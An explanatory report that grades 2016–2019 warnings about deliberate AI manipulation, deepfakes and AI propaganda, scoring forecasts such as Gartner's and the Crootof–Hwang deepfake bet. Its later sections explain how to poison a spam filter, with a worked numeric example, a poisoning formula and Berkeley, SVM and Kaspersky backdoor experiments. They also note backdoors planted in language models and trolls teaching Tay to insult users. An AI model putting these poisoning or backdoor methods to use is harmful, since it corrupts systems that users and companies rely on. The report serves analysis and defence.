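# Early Warnings About Deliberate AI Manipulation, 2016–2019, and What Came True

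## What was warned of between 2016 and 2019

People can tamper with artificial intelligence (AI) to make it fail in ways that suit them, and they can use AI that works properly to deceive others. Between 2016 and 2019, a fairly small group of researchers, officials and policy analysts published warnings about both. They expected attackers to corrupt AI systems through their training data, deliberately build prejudice into them, and use them for propaganda and forgery. AI at the time could label photographs very well but hold only a limited conversation, and much of what the warnings described had happened only in laboratories.

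### Some terms

Most modern AI uses machine learning. Instead of writing out rules for a program, engineers give it many examples, called training data, and it adjusts itself until it handles them well. A classifier is a program that has learned in this way to sort things into categories. To make a spam filter, for instance, engineers collect emails that people have marked as spam or genuine, and the program learns which features go with each label. It then sorts new mail without help.

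Systems that learn from examples have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Someone who slips doctored examples into the training data can teach the system something its makers never intended, which researchers call data poisoning. Someone with no access to the training data can instead alter an input so that the finished system misreads it. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The technology researcher danah boyd (2017) described an experiment in which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues changed pictures of stop signs so subtly that people still saw stop signs, but the classifier labeled them yield signs.

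A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text, typically by predicting the next word. Today's chatbots run on such models. A bot is a much simpler program that posts on a schedule, passes on content when something triggers it, or gives stock answers to simple questions. In *The MADCOM Future* (2017), the American diplomat Matt Chessen wrote that propagandists at the time relied mainly on simple bots without AI, and that one person with little technical knowledge could run hundreds of them on Twitter.

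An influence operation is a coordinated and usually disguised effort to shift public opinion or behaviour. It may use bots, paid staff, unwitting volunteers or all of these. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video, image or recording that shows a person doing or saying something they did not.

### Manipulating the system, manipulating the public

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) defines the subject's scope most carefully. It considers two different activities, in which someone either "deploys AI technology or compromises an AI system" to undermine somebody else's security.

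An attacker can compromise an AI system through its training data or its inputs and make it give wrong answers, so that a spam filter passes spam or a car misreads a sign. Someone who uses AI against the public needs no flaw in the system, because the software does what its user wants and the targets are the people who read or watch the result. Engineers can check data and harden software, but they have no equivalent fix for people, and Brundage and colleagues thought it would probably be much harder to secure people against manipulation than to secure machines against hacking.

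Some cases belong to both kinds. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Internet trolls manipulated it into picking up inflammatory language, which it then used with other people, and Microsoft took it offline.

### What the writers had in front of them

The 2016 US presidential election influenced most of this literature. Staff of the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media and tried to set Americans against one another. The fullest official account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose second volume, on social media, appeared in October 2019. The committee traced the planning back to at least 2014, when the agency sent two operatives to the United States to gather intelligence. It counted more than 61,500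 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. The agency spent about $1.25 million a month, but only about $100,000 over two years on the paid advertisements that took up much of the early press coverage. Race was its most common theme, and one of its Facebook pages, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements. The agency became more active after election day, and its Instagram activity rose by 238 percent.

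Those numbers measure output and reach, not how many people changed their minds. Similarly, in 2018 Brundage and colleagues saw evidence that political bots helped to spread false news, but found it unclear how far the bots shaped opinion. Much of the campaign was also done by hand. The committee described the posts as the original creations of the agency's operatives, and in 2017 Chessen likewise described propaganda in general as written by people and distributed by bots. Warnings about AI propaganda were therefore guesses about what would happen to a labour-intensive business once the labour became cheap.

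Forgery was advancing faster. In 2014 researchers had introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces images and learns from the feedback of another that judges whether they look real. The earliest faces made this way were crude, but by 2017, Brundage and colleagues wrote, the best synthetic images were nearly indistinguishable from photographs. Over roughly five years, the best image classifiers had also improved from about 70 percent correct on a standard test to 98 percent, compared with 95 percent for people.

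Fake video and audio were less advanced. Chessen listed three demonstrations: Face2Face, which changed a speaker's facial expressions in existing footage in real time; a University of Washington video of Barack Obama delivering a speech to a supplied audio track; and Lyrebird's software, which copied voices, including Donald Trump's, from samples. He judged the Face2Face results realistic but not yet perfect. In late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were still writing, Reddit users began posting pornographic videos with other people's faces swapped in, and both the clips and the technique became known as "deepfakes". Reddit and several other sites cracked down, with partial success. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues judged that recording and authentication technology was still ahead of forgery.

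The evidence on chatbots was harder to interpret. Microsoft's Mandarin chatbot Xiaoice had twenty million registered users and averaged twenty-three exchanges per conversation, which Chessen took as a sign of real engagement. But it needed a team of engineers to maintain that performance, and Chessen thought a company or a state could use the technology but the general public could not.

Meanwhile, the public argument about AI ethics was mostly about unintended harm. One often-repeated case came from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who searched for her own name on Google and got advertisements offering to check whether she had a criminal record. She then searched for a range of common Black and white names, and only the Black names brought up such advertisements. Google had not told its system to treat the names differently. Searchers clicked on these advertisements more often when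 they had typed a Black name, and the system learned from the clicks. In a Carnegie Council interview, *The Risks and Rewards of Big Data, Algorithms, and Machine Learning* (2017), boyd said that these systems try to amplify what was good in the past, so when the past is flawed they amplify the flaws.

Brundage and colleagues remarked that scholars had so far given more attention to unintentional misuse, such as algorithmic bias, than to deliberate attacks. But the bias debate made such attacks easier to imagine, because readers who already accepted that a machine could learn prejudice from data could also see that someone might put it there on purpose.

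### The four main documents

Two of them came out in the same week. On September 26, 2017 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published Chessen's report. Chessen had spent the previous year as a State Department fellow at George Washington University, studying how AI might change propaganda, and wrote mainly for the US government. MADCOM is his abbreviation for machine-driven communications that use AI for political manipulation. He claimed that within a few years such tools would let propagandists tailor messages to individuals at almost no extra cost per target, and that people without AI of their own could not compete. He therefore recommended that Homeland Security protect the public from foreign online propaganda, and that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies build unattributed tools of the same kind as a deterrent.

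Chessen was the boldest forecaster of the four. He called an internet swamped by machine-made speech a "highly probable vision" of the next several years. Yet his report sets out three scenarios for the coming decade: an unrestrained information war, an arms race between propagandists and detection tools, and a lockdown in which states control what people may say online. According to a footnote, the outcome would depend on how fast the technologies developed, the balance between detection and disguise, and whether the new tools would be worth their cost when "dumb" bots and human trolls already did the job. That last doubt is serious, given how much the Internet Research Agency had managed with ordinary staff.

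Danah boyd, who styles the name in lower case, gave a keynote that week at the Strata Data Conference in New York, titled "Your data is being manipulated". The organiser, O'Reilly, posted a highlight from it on September 28. At the time boyd was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and president of Data & Society, a research institute. Most of the audience built systems out of data, and boyd wanted them to test how their work would hold up against hostile people before such people attacked it.

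In the talk, boyd traced this kind of manipulation from search engines to AI. In 2003, readers of the columnist Dan Savage linked in large numbers to a website that gave Senator Rick Santorum's name an obscene meaning, which pushed the site up the search results. Later groups learned to manipulate Twitter's trending topics and Facebook's news feed in similar ways. According to boyd, the same loose networks, along with state actors, were now turning to the data companies use to train their AI, much of it from Reddit and Twitter, and engineers who believed they could clean this data were wrong. The evidence was boyd's own observation of "countless actors" experimenting, none of whom boyd identified. In the same talk, boyd gave no date by which the attacks would succeed, and conceded that most successful ones so far had come from researchers and that attempts on mainstream systems had not achieved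 much.

#### The 2018 report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2018, is the longest of the documents and has the most explicit method. It grew out of a workshop titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on February 19 and 20, 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired the workshop. The guests included specialists in cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons, counterterrorism and AI safety. A year of further research and redrafting followed. In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, Cussins (2018) counts 26 authors from 14 institutions, including the AI company OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

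*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years, and it focuses on machine learning. It leaves out indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise without any malicious party, such as companies cutting corners on safety as they race one another. It divides the remaining threats into digital security, physical security (chiefly drones and other robots) and political security, which covers surveillance, propaganda and forgery.

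From a few general properties of AI they then derived three expectations.

One warning was that existing threats would expand. An AI system that can do a task once can usually repeat it many times at little cost, and the software spreads easily. More people can therefore afford a given attack, those who could already carry it out can do so more often, and it becomes worthwhile to target people who were not worth the trouble before. The standard example was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent message for one particular person. A good message takes skilled research and writing. If software does that work, the attacker doesn't even need to share a language with the victim.

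Some new threats would come from using AI for tasks that people can hardly do, such as convincingly imitating a stranger's voice. Others would exist only because defenders had started to use AI, such as adversarial examples that fool a car's classifier.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also predicted that the typical character of attacks would change. Attackers have usually had to choose between many crude attempts and a few careful ones. Because automation eases that trade-off, the paper predicted that attacks would become more effective and more finely targeted. It also predicted that they would be harder to trace, since a person who works through a machine can stay hidden, and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

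They qualified all three expectations with "Absent the development of adequate defenses". This makes the forecasts harder to check, because a threat might have failed to arrive either because the forecast was wrong or because somebody acted on the warning.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) did not present its scenarios, some of them short stories about hacked cleaning robots and predictive policing, as "definitive forecasts". Some might not be technically possible within five years, others might be possible but never happen, and a few were already happening on a small scale. Many disagreements remained among the co-authors, and not every workshop participant endorsed every finding. The co-authors also wrote that they knew of no publicly documented cyberattack in which the attacker had used AI.

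The report's five-year limit is not entirely firm. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019) repeated it, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the report's co-authors, told the University of Cambridge that they had imagined the next five to ten years. Counting from publication, that moves the deadline from February 2023 to as late as February 2028, so an event in 2025 would be late under the first deadline but on time under the second. The five-year limit is more likely to be what the 26 authors agreed on, because it appears in the report itself.

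#### Yeung's article

*When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, a short opinion piece by Douglas Yeung, appeared on Scientific American's former blog network on October 19, 2018. Starting from the debate about bias in AI, Yeung, a behavioral scientist at the nonprofit research organisation RAND, argued that attackers could deliberately bias AI systems by hiding bias in the data the systems learn from. He wrote that attackers could plausibly deny doing so because so much data is already biased. They could train a system on data known to be skewed and call the outcome an oversight. Yeung acknowledged that the idea of poisoning data was not new, and that US intelligence officials had already warned of attackers who might quietly alter data.

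Almost every warning in the piece contains "could" or "might". It reports no case of a deliberate bias attack and gives no probability or date, so it is best read as describing an opportunity for such attacks. Yeung also partly abandoned the distinction between accident and intent, arguing that biased systems do damage whatever the motive. He discussed the same remedies already on offer for accidental bias: a more diverse workforce, broader training data and more openness about how algorithms reach their results.

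The four documents are not independent of one another. Brundage and colleagues cite Chessen's report, and both documents point to Face2Face. Brundage and colleagues also use altered stop signs to explain how a classifier fails, as boyd does. Some of the agreement among these writers comes from having seen the same demonstrations in the same two or three years.

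## How the warnings are scored, and the few that gave numbers

Of the four documents, only *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave a reasonably clear deadline, and none gave a probability that its warnings would come true. Grading a warning therefore mostly means checking whether someone did what it described outside a laboratory, whether the method and the kind of people involved matched the prediction, whether it happened in time, and whether it had the predicted effect.

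Each warning then gets one of six grades.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Came true | All five answers are yes (the question about effect drops out if the author predicted none) |
| Came true late | Everything fits except the date |
| Came true in another form | The harm came about, but through a different method or a different kind of actor |
| Attempted without the predicted effect | People did it, but the predicted consequence did not follow, or nobody has shown that it did |
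| Has not happened | There is no documented incident up to December 2026 |
| Cannot be scored | The wording is too loose to check, nobody has collected the necessary figures, or the deadline is still ahead |

A documented incident is a real case that a company, court, government, researcher or established news outlet has reported. If a warning was wrong in more than one way, the most serious error determines its grade. A missing effect is the most serious, followed by a different method or actor, and then lateness. For example, if a predicted propaganda campaign appeared two years late and changed nobody's mind, the warning is graded "attempted without the predicted effect".

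Authors who wrote "could" were not strictly predicting anything, since something possible may never happen. This report still grades their warnings as if they had written "somebody will", because otherwise nothing could count against Yeung's article or most of the others. This is harsher than the authors intended. For these warnings, "has not happened" means that nobody is known to have done what the author described, and the author may still have been right to warn about it.

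*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is scored on its own five-year limit, to February 2023. Chessen gave only "several years" for the main predictions. They also get five years, to September 2022, because Brundage and colleagues were looking at much the same technology. Chessen's three scenarios covered a decade and stay open until September 2027. Boyd and Yeung gave no date, and it would be unfair to invent one and then mark them late, so anything up to December 2026 counts. That gives Yeung more than eight years and boyd more than nine. Such a generous limit makes any warning look better, so the year of the first real case is worth knowing alongside the grade.

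### What distorts the scores

The most common problem is loose wording. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote that deepfakes, if made and timed well enough, were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". The prediction has no deadline, so an election without a deepfake doesn't refute it. It is also unclear what would confirm it, since someone would have to show that a video changed enough votes to decide the result.

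Hindsight also affects which warnings people remember. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, opens with a forecast that the security firm Nisos made a year before the election, that deepfakes would not be widely used in disinformation. Nisos was right, and Meneses calls its view a clear minority opinion at the time. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024) revisited a sceptic's 2018 wager after events had gone the sceptic's way. Someone who collected only such pieces would think the sceptics had been very good forecasters, just as someone who collected only the warnings that came true would overrate the alarmists. The best protection is to grade every prediction in a document, including the dull and embarrassing ones.

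"Has not happened" means that nobody has reported it. When people taught Tay to insult strangers, they did it openly, and the public noticed within hours. But someone who secretly alters a company's training data has good reason to keep silent, and so may the company if it finds out. The score is therefore less certain for hidden attacks such as data poisoning than for propaganda, which needs an audience.

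Databases of AI incidents are the obvious place to look for reported cases, but they have their own biases. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection, held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that because its entries come from the media, it under-represents minor events and over-represents famous ones. A rising count could mean that AI systems do more harm per use, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Reports also arrive late. For self-driving cars the average delay was 170 days, so if other kinds of incident lag as much, the second half of 2026 is still thinly covered.

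Abraham and colleagues could check the self-driving figures against better data, because California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision and the miles they drive. No one collects comparable data from propagandists. Abraham and colleagues also warn about how claims move between databases and the press. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the claim to a study.

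Finally, people may act on a warning and so prevent what it predicted. Meneses argues that this happened with deepfakes in the 2020 US election. Politicians and academics had predicted that fake videos would disrupt the election, but malicious ones played almost no part, and Meneses gives the warnings much of the credit. Facebook and Twitter wrote rules against manipulated video, California banned maliciously deceptive recordings of candidates within 60 days of an election, and the public became warier.

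The timing weakens this argument. Deepfakes were also absent from the November 2018 midterms, more than a year before those rules and that law took effect. Meneses also gives a reason that has little to do with warnings, which is that good deepfakes were still expensive and difficult to make, while selective editing and plain lies worked well enough. That can explain why deepfakes were absent from both elections, whereas the new rules can explain only the later one. A defence should therefore excuse a failed warning only if there is evidence of attempts it stopped. The same test should apply to the proviso about adequate defences in Brundage and colleagues' forecasts.

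### A bet over cocktails

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Tim Hwang, who directed the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard and MIT, bet against it. Shortly before the midterms, Wired, as quoted by Political Wire, reported that the video had to receive more than two million views before anyone debunked it. *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018) describes the condition slightly differently, as a fake video about a political candidate. According to that account, the "yes" camp would win Manhattans and the "no" camp tiki drinks.

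These terms are much better than those of most warnings of the time. They include a deadline, a number and a particular technology, and they count elections anywhere in the world, so Crootof did not depend on one country's election. They also have a small gap, because a fake so good that nobody exposed it could have swung an election without anyone knowing that the condition was close to being met.

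Hwang won. On December 13, 2018, Hwang reported in Undark that deepfakes had not appeared in the midterms. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the midterms, and concluded that they had so far had little influence on elections in the United States or elsewhere. Meneses quotes Matt Price of the security company ZeroFox, who in 2019 had still not seen a deepfake in circulation that he considered genuinely malicious.

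The event that came closest to changing the outcome happened on the last day of the year, when Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, gave a New Year's address by video after months of illness out of public view. He moved stiffly, a political rival declared the video a deepfake, and in January soldiers attempted a coup. But according to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, forensic analysis has not shown that the video was a deepfake, and illness, make-up and cosmetic surgery probably explain how he looked. The video also had nothing to do with an election campaign.

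Two million views was a fairly reasonable bar. In May 2019 somebody slowed down a recording of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to be drunk and slurring her words. Biometric Update reported that the video passed 2.2 million views on one Facebook page within 48 hours. It came five months too late for Crootof and used no AI. It fits Hwang's December explanation that propagandists want results with little effort and could already get them with simple edits.

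### What one result is worth

Suppose that two people had given probabilities for Crootof's video, one of 80 percent and the other of 20 percent. (Crootof and Hwang only bet drinks, so nobody should read exact figures into their positions.) The usual way to mark such forecasts comes from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and then calculate

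(probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1, so lower is better. No video appeared, so the outcome counts as 0. The forecaster who said 20 percent scores 0.2² = 0.04, and the one who said 80 percent scores 0.8² = 0.64. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The sceptic scored much better, but on only one event. Someone who forecasts 80 percent expects to be wrong one time in five, and this may have been one of those times. Still, the result is some evidence for the sceptic's estimate. The chance that no video would appear was 80 percent if the sceptic's figure of 20 percent was right, and 20 percent if the other forecaster's figure of 80 percent was right. The result is therefore four times as likely under the sceptic's estimate. A reader who had thought the two estimates equally plausible should now give the sceptic's about an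 80 percent chance of being the right one. A reader who had favoured the higher estimate by nine to one should still favour it by nine to four.

Repetition is what makes the score useful. If q is the true chance of an event and p is the forecast, the average score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first part is the forecaster's own error, and it disappears only when p equals q, so forecasters score best over many questions by stating the probabilities they believe. Over a long run of events that happen 80 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 80 percent averages 0.16 and one who says 20 percent averages 0.52. Several dozen events are enough to tell the two forecasters apart.

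In December 2018 Hwang made a second prediction, that deepfakes would not feature significantly in the 2020 elections, and it was also correct. Together the two results favour the sceptic by less than the factor of sixteen that independent results would give, because the cost of making deepfakes and the ease of cruder methods kept them out of both elections. Neither result tests Hwang's broader remark in the same article, that deepfakes might never become a significant threat, since the bet covered only seven months of 2018 and the second prediction only the 2020 elections.

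### Gartner's predictions

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, included two predictions about false information in its annual list of predictions in October 2017. The first was that by 2020 fake content would outpace AI's ability to detect it, which Gartner expected to create "digital distrust" (MediaPost, *Fake Content To Outpace AI's Ability To Detect It By 2020*, 2017). The second was that by 2022 most people in mature economies would consume more false information than true.

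The 2020 prediction includes a year, but "outpace" is ambiguous. It could mean, for example, that forgers would make more fakes than software could check, or that the best fakes would get past the best detectors.

There is decent evidence on the second. In September 2019 Facebook announced a $10 million contest to find software that could spot deepfakes, with Amazon and Microsoft among its partners, and the results came out in June 2020. According to Simonite, whom Meneses quotes, the winning program missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test collection. Fortune (2020) adds that the top entrants had ignored the clues human experts rely on, such as a file's metadata and subtle traces in the pixels. Facebook thought either that those clues were no use for deepfakes or that machine-learning specialists did not know about them. So the contest may have understated how well detectors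 could do using all the available clues.

Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a paper for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, expected a long stalemate between creation and detection. Detectors learn from examples, so they do well against popular fakery tools, which leave many examples online, and badly against a new tool built for one operation. By that account, creation had outpaced detection for some fakes but not for others. Gartner's prediction cannot be scored, because Gartner never defined the race between creation and detection, and nobody measured the resulting distrust. A generous reader could still say that it came true, at least for new kinds of fakes.

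The 2022 prediction is much easier to judge. Fox News reported at the time that the analysts Magnus Revang and Whit Andrews justified it by saying that people seek out information that agrees with what they already believe, and that false information will always cost less to make than to detect. An editor at the conservative site PJ Media told Fox News that the outlook was less dire, because readers were becoming more sceptical.

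Researchers have found that people see little false news. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined records of what Americans watched on television and did on computers and phones between 2016 and 2018. News of every kind made up at most 14.2 percent of their daily media use, and fake news made up 0.15 percent. Fake news was therefore roughly 1 percent of the news they consumed. For Gartner's prediction to be right, the share had to be more than half.

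The figure misses some false claims because it counts by source. It includes sites known for publishing false stories, but not a false claim in a respectable newspaper, a politician's lie on live television or a rumour in a private message. But the true figure would have to be almost fifty times higher for false news to equal the rest of the news.

False news also reaches people very unevenly. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to registered voters and found that 1 percent of them accounted for 80 percent of exposures to fake news sources. Gartner's prediction was about most people, who saw very little fake news in this study.

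Exposure also did not grow as the deadline approached. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, estimated that 26.2 percent of Americans visited at least one such site during that campaign, down from 44.3 percent in 2016. All three studies cover the United States, and none reaches 2022, so they can't show what happened in every mature economy that year. Even so, the prediction did not come true, as the gap was too wide to close in two years without an extraordinary change.

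The reasoning was wrong as well as the number. Revang and Andrews may well have been right that lies are cheap to produce. Production costs affect how much false material exists, but how much of it people consume depends on what they choose to look at, and in the American data most of that was not news.

Gartner's third prediction, from October 2019, was that through 2022, 30 percent of all AI cyberattacks would use data poisoning, adversarial examples or model theft. Model theft means copying somebody else's AI system, for instance by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new system on the answers. Of the three predictions, only this one gave a percentage for attacks on AI systems, and it is the hardest to check.

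The 30 percent forecast cannot be scored, because no one has a list of all AI cyberattacks through 2022 from which to count those that used one of the three methods. The term "AI cyberattacks" is also ambiguous. If it means attacks on AI systems, the three methods cover a large part of what an attacker could do, and 30 percent looks too low. If it also includes attacks that use AI, such as automated phishing, 30 percent looks far too high.

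### What 1,116 people expected by 2027

In the summer of 2017, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists, scholars and others whether changes that reduce lies and misinformation would improve the online information environment over the next ten years. Of the 1,116 people who answered, 51 percent expected no improvement and 49 percent expected improvement (Pew Research Center, 2017). The sample was not scientific, so these percentages apply only to the people who replied.

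The 51 percent is a share of votes, not a probability. Scoring it as a probability would give the group a Brier score of 0.24 if things have not improved and 0.26 if they have, about the same as the 0.25 for answering 50 percent. But the respondents may all have been close to undecided, or half may have been 90 percent sure of one answer and half 90 percent sure of the other. In the second case the average respondent will score about 0.41 whatever happens, which is much worse. The questionnaire asked people to pick a side and explain it, so there is no way to tell how confident they were.

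The question would also be hard to settle. "Not improved" covers both an internet that stayed the same and one that got much worse, and the organisers did not specify a measurement for deciding between the answers.

Some of the written replies in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online* were more specific. Axel Bender, of the Australian government's defence research group, expected that AI detectors would not be good enough to recognise sophisticated misinformation. Jan Schaffer, the director of a journalism centre, thought so many people would be making fake videos of officials that nobody could shut them all down. The film-maker Tiffany Shlain feared that it would become harder to tell a person's writing from a bot's. Researchers could look for evidence of each of these outcomes, but none of the three respondents gave a probability.

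The ten years covered by the canvass's main question end in the summer of 2027. The canvass cannot be scored yet, and the deadline will not help much unless people agree on a measure of the "information environment" before then.

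## Corrupting systems that sort, filter and learn from users

Nobody keeps a count of attacks on AI systems that could show whether Gartner's 2019 forecast was right, but there are enough individual cases to check the claims from boyd and from Brundage and colleagues about such attacks. Most of these cases involve systems that keep learning from data the public supplies, such as spam filters and virus scanners. Spammers constantly change their messages, so companies have to keep retraining their filters on new mail, some of which comes from the spammers.

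### How to move the line

A hypothetical spam filter is trained on 500 spam emails and 500 genuine ones. Each word's score is the share of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of genuine mail that contains it. "Lottery" appears in 100 spam messages (20 percent) and 5 genuine ones (1 percent), so it scores 20/(20 + 1), or 0.95. "Invoice" appears in 5 spam messages (1 percent) and 50 genuine ones (10 percent), so it scores 1/(1 + 10), or 0.09. The filter averages the scores of the words in each new message and blocks the message if the average is above 0.6.

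A spammer who wants lottery messages to get through can open some email accounts, send them 100 such messages and click "not spam" on each. At the next retraining, the filter counts those messages as genuine. The word "lottery" then appears in 105 of 600 genuine messages, or 17.5 percent, and its score falls to 20/(20 + 17.5), or 0.53. The limit is still 0.6, so a message made up of words like that, which the filter used to block, would now reach the inbox. Researchers call this shifting the decision boundary, the line a classifier draws between its categories.

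An attacker can also make the filter block genuine mail. This time the attacker sends 100 obvious spam messages stuffed with "invoice" and other everyday business words, and the recipients correctly mark them as spam. "Invoice" now appears in 105 of 600 spam messages, its score rises to 17.5/(17.5 + 10), or 0.64, and genuine business mail starts going to the junk folder.

These attackers are guessing which messages will do the most damage. Researchers prefer to ask what the worst possible choice would be. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2018), a history of attacks on machine learning, give the standard formulation, which in simplified notation is:

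Attacker: choose P to make L(V, w*) as large as possible

Company: w* is the w that makes L(T ∪ P, w) as small as possible

T is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, which the attacker can choose only within certain limits, and T ∪ P is the two combined. The letter w stands for everything the model learns, such as the word scores above, and L, the loss, measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. V is a separate set of clean examples on which the attacker checks the damage. The company's line describes ordinary training, in which the company fits the model to T ∪ P as well as it can without knowing that P is there. The attacker looks for the P that makes the resulting model do worst on V.

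If the attacker wants particular mistakes rather than general failure, the formula needs only a small change. The attacker relabels V with the desired wrong answers and chooses P to minimize the loss on that set.

The problem is hard because the attacker can influence the model's learned parameters, w, only through the poisoned examples, P. To find out what a small change to one poisoned example would do, the attacker has to train the model again. Mathematical shortcuts exist for simple models, but Biggio and Roli found them impractical for deep neural networks and devised an approximation that needs less computation.

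### The early experiments

Researchers were poisoning classifiers in the laboratory about ten years before boyd's talk. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could write the text of an email but not its headers, and that the victim would always label the attack emails as spam. In the simplest attack, each email contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. With 101 of these emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much genuine mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it.

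The well-known figure of 1 percent understates the size of the attack because it is a share of messages, and each attack email was as long as a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues themselves pointed out that the 204 attack emails contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail.

They also tried to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include. With 300 attack emails added to a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed only 30 percent of the words changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the target emails, though there were only 20 targets.

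The Berkeley group's main defence was to train small filters with and without each incoming email and throw out any email that made the results noticeably worse. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary email without flagging any ordinary spam. It failed against the attack targeting a single email, because that attack is meant to affect a message that has not arrived yet and has little effect on how the filter handles existing mail.

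Four years later Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tackled the two-level problem directly in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two categories with the widest gap it can find. They took an image of a handwritten 7, labelled it as a 1, and altered its pixels step by step in whichever direction raised the error most, updating the classifier after every step. The lower part of the 7 straightened until it looked rather like a 1. In their example runs, adding a single poisoned image to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent.

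Biggio and colleagues assumed close to a worst case, in which the attacker knew the training data and controlled the labels. They noted that a spammer would not normally control the labels, because a spam filter takes them from its users.

### What spammers, rivals and trolls did

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spam groups try to throw Gmail's filter off by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not name the groups or say whether any extra spam got through.

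Bursztein recommended that a company limit how much any small group of users can add to the training data, and that it run each new version of the filter alongside the old one on the same mail to look for suspicious differences. The company should also keep a hand-checked set of examples that every new version must classify correctly before release.

A big mail service gets some protection from its size. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an experiment by the Russian security company Kaspersky on its own system for quarantining suspicious mail. The staff played an attacker who wanted a rival company's email quarantined. Such an attacker, having no control over the training labels, would send spam with technical headers like the rival's and include obvious phishing links so that the rest of the system would automatically label it as spam. But the poisoned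 emails had to make up about 5 percent of the training data, which for a model trained on 100 million emails means more than 5 million messages. Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect such an attack.

A backdoor required much less poisoned data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns from such data and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers later planted backdoors in language models as well. Kaspersky's trigger was a date inside the message identifier that matched the day of the model's release. On that day, the model would quarantine the rival's mail. This took only 0.1 percent of the training data, or about 100,000 messages in the same example. The usual accuracy measures barely changed in either attack. Kaspersky then devised a more sensitive statistical test, which caught most of the attacks but missed a backdoor with a trigger date a year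 in the future. A careful attack of this kind on a real filter might go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

#### Virus scanners

Attackers had manipulated virus scanners several years earlier. Antivirus companies share suspicious files with one another, partly through VirusTotal, a website where anyone can have dozens of scanners check a file. In 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files there, and several antivirus products began to flag harmless files as malicious. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that it was one of the companies affected, and that the leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to work out the motive and agree on a response. It said nobody had identified the culprit.

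Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, reported claims by two former Kaspersky employees that the company had begun a secret campaign more than ten years earlier to trick products from Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others into flagging harmless files. They said Kaspersky made doctored copies of such files. If a copy looked enough like the original, a rival's scanner would treat both as dangerous, and some products deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers.

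Kaspersky denied this and told Reuters that in November 2012 somebody had tricked its own product into flagging files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. The journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2015), then reported that both Kaspersky and its main Russian competitor, Dr.Web, had experimented with ways to expose vendors who accepted shared verdicts without checking them. Krebs's source was Dr.Web's chief executive, who had a clear stake in the matter.

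Whoever was responsible, customers lost the use of harmless files on their computers. Security executives told Reuters that the damage was hard to measure because scanners flag clean files by mistake for many other reasons. It is also unclear how much machine learning was involved. Biggio and Roli list the affair as a real case of poisoning, but a company that copies a competitor's verdict can make the same mistake without using machine learning.

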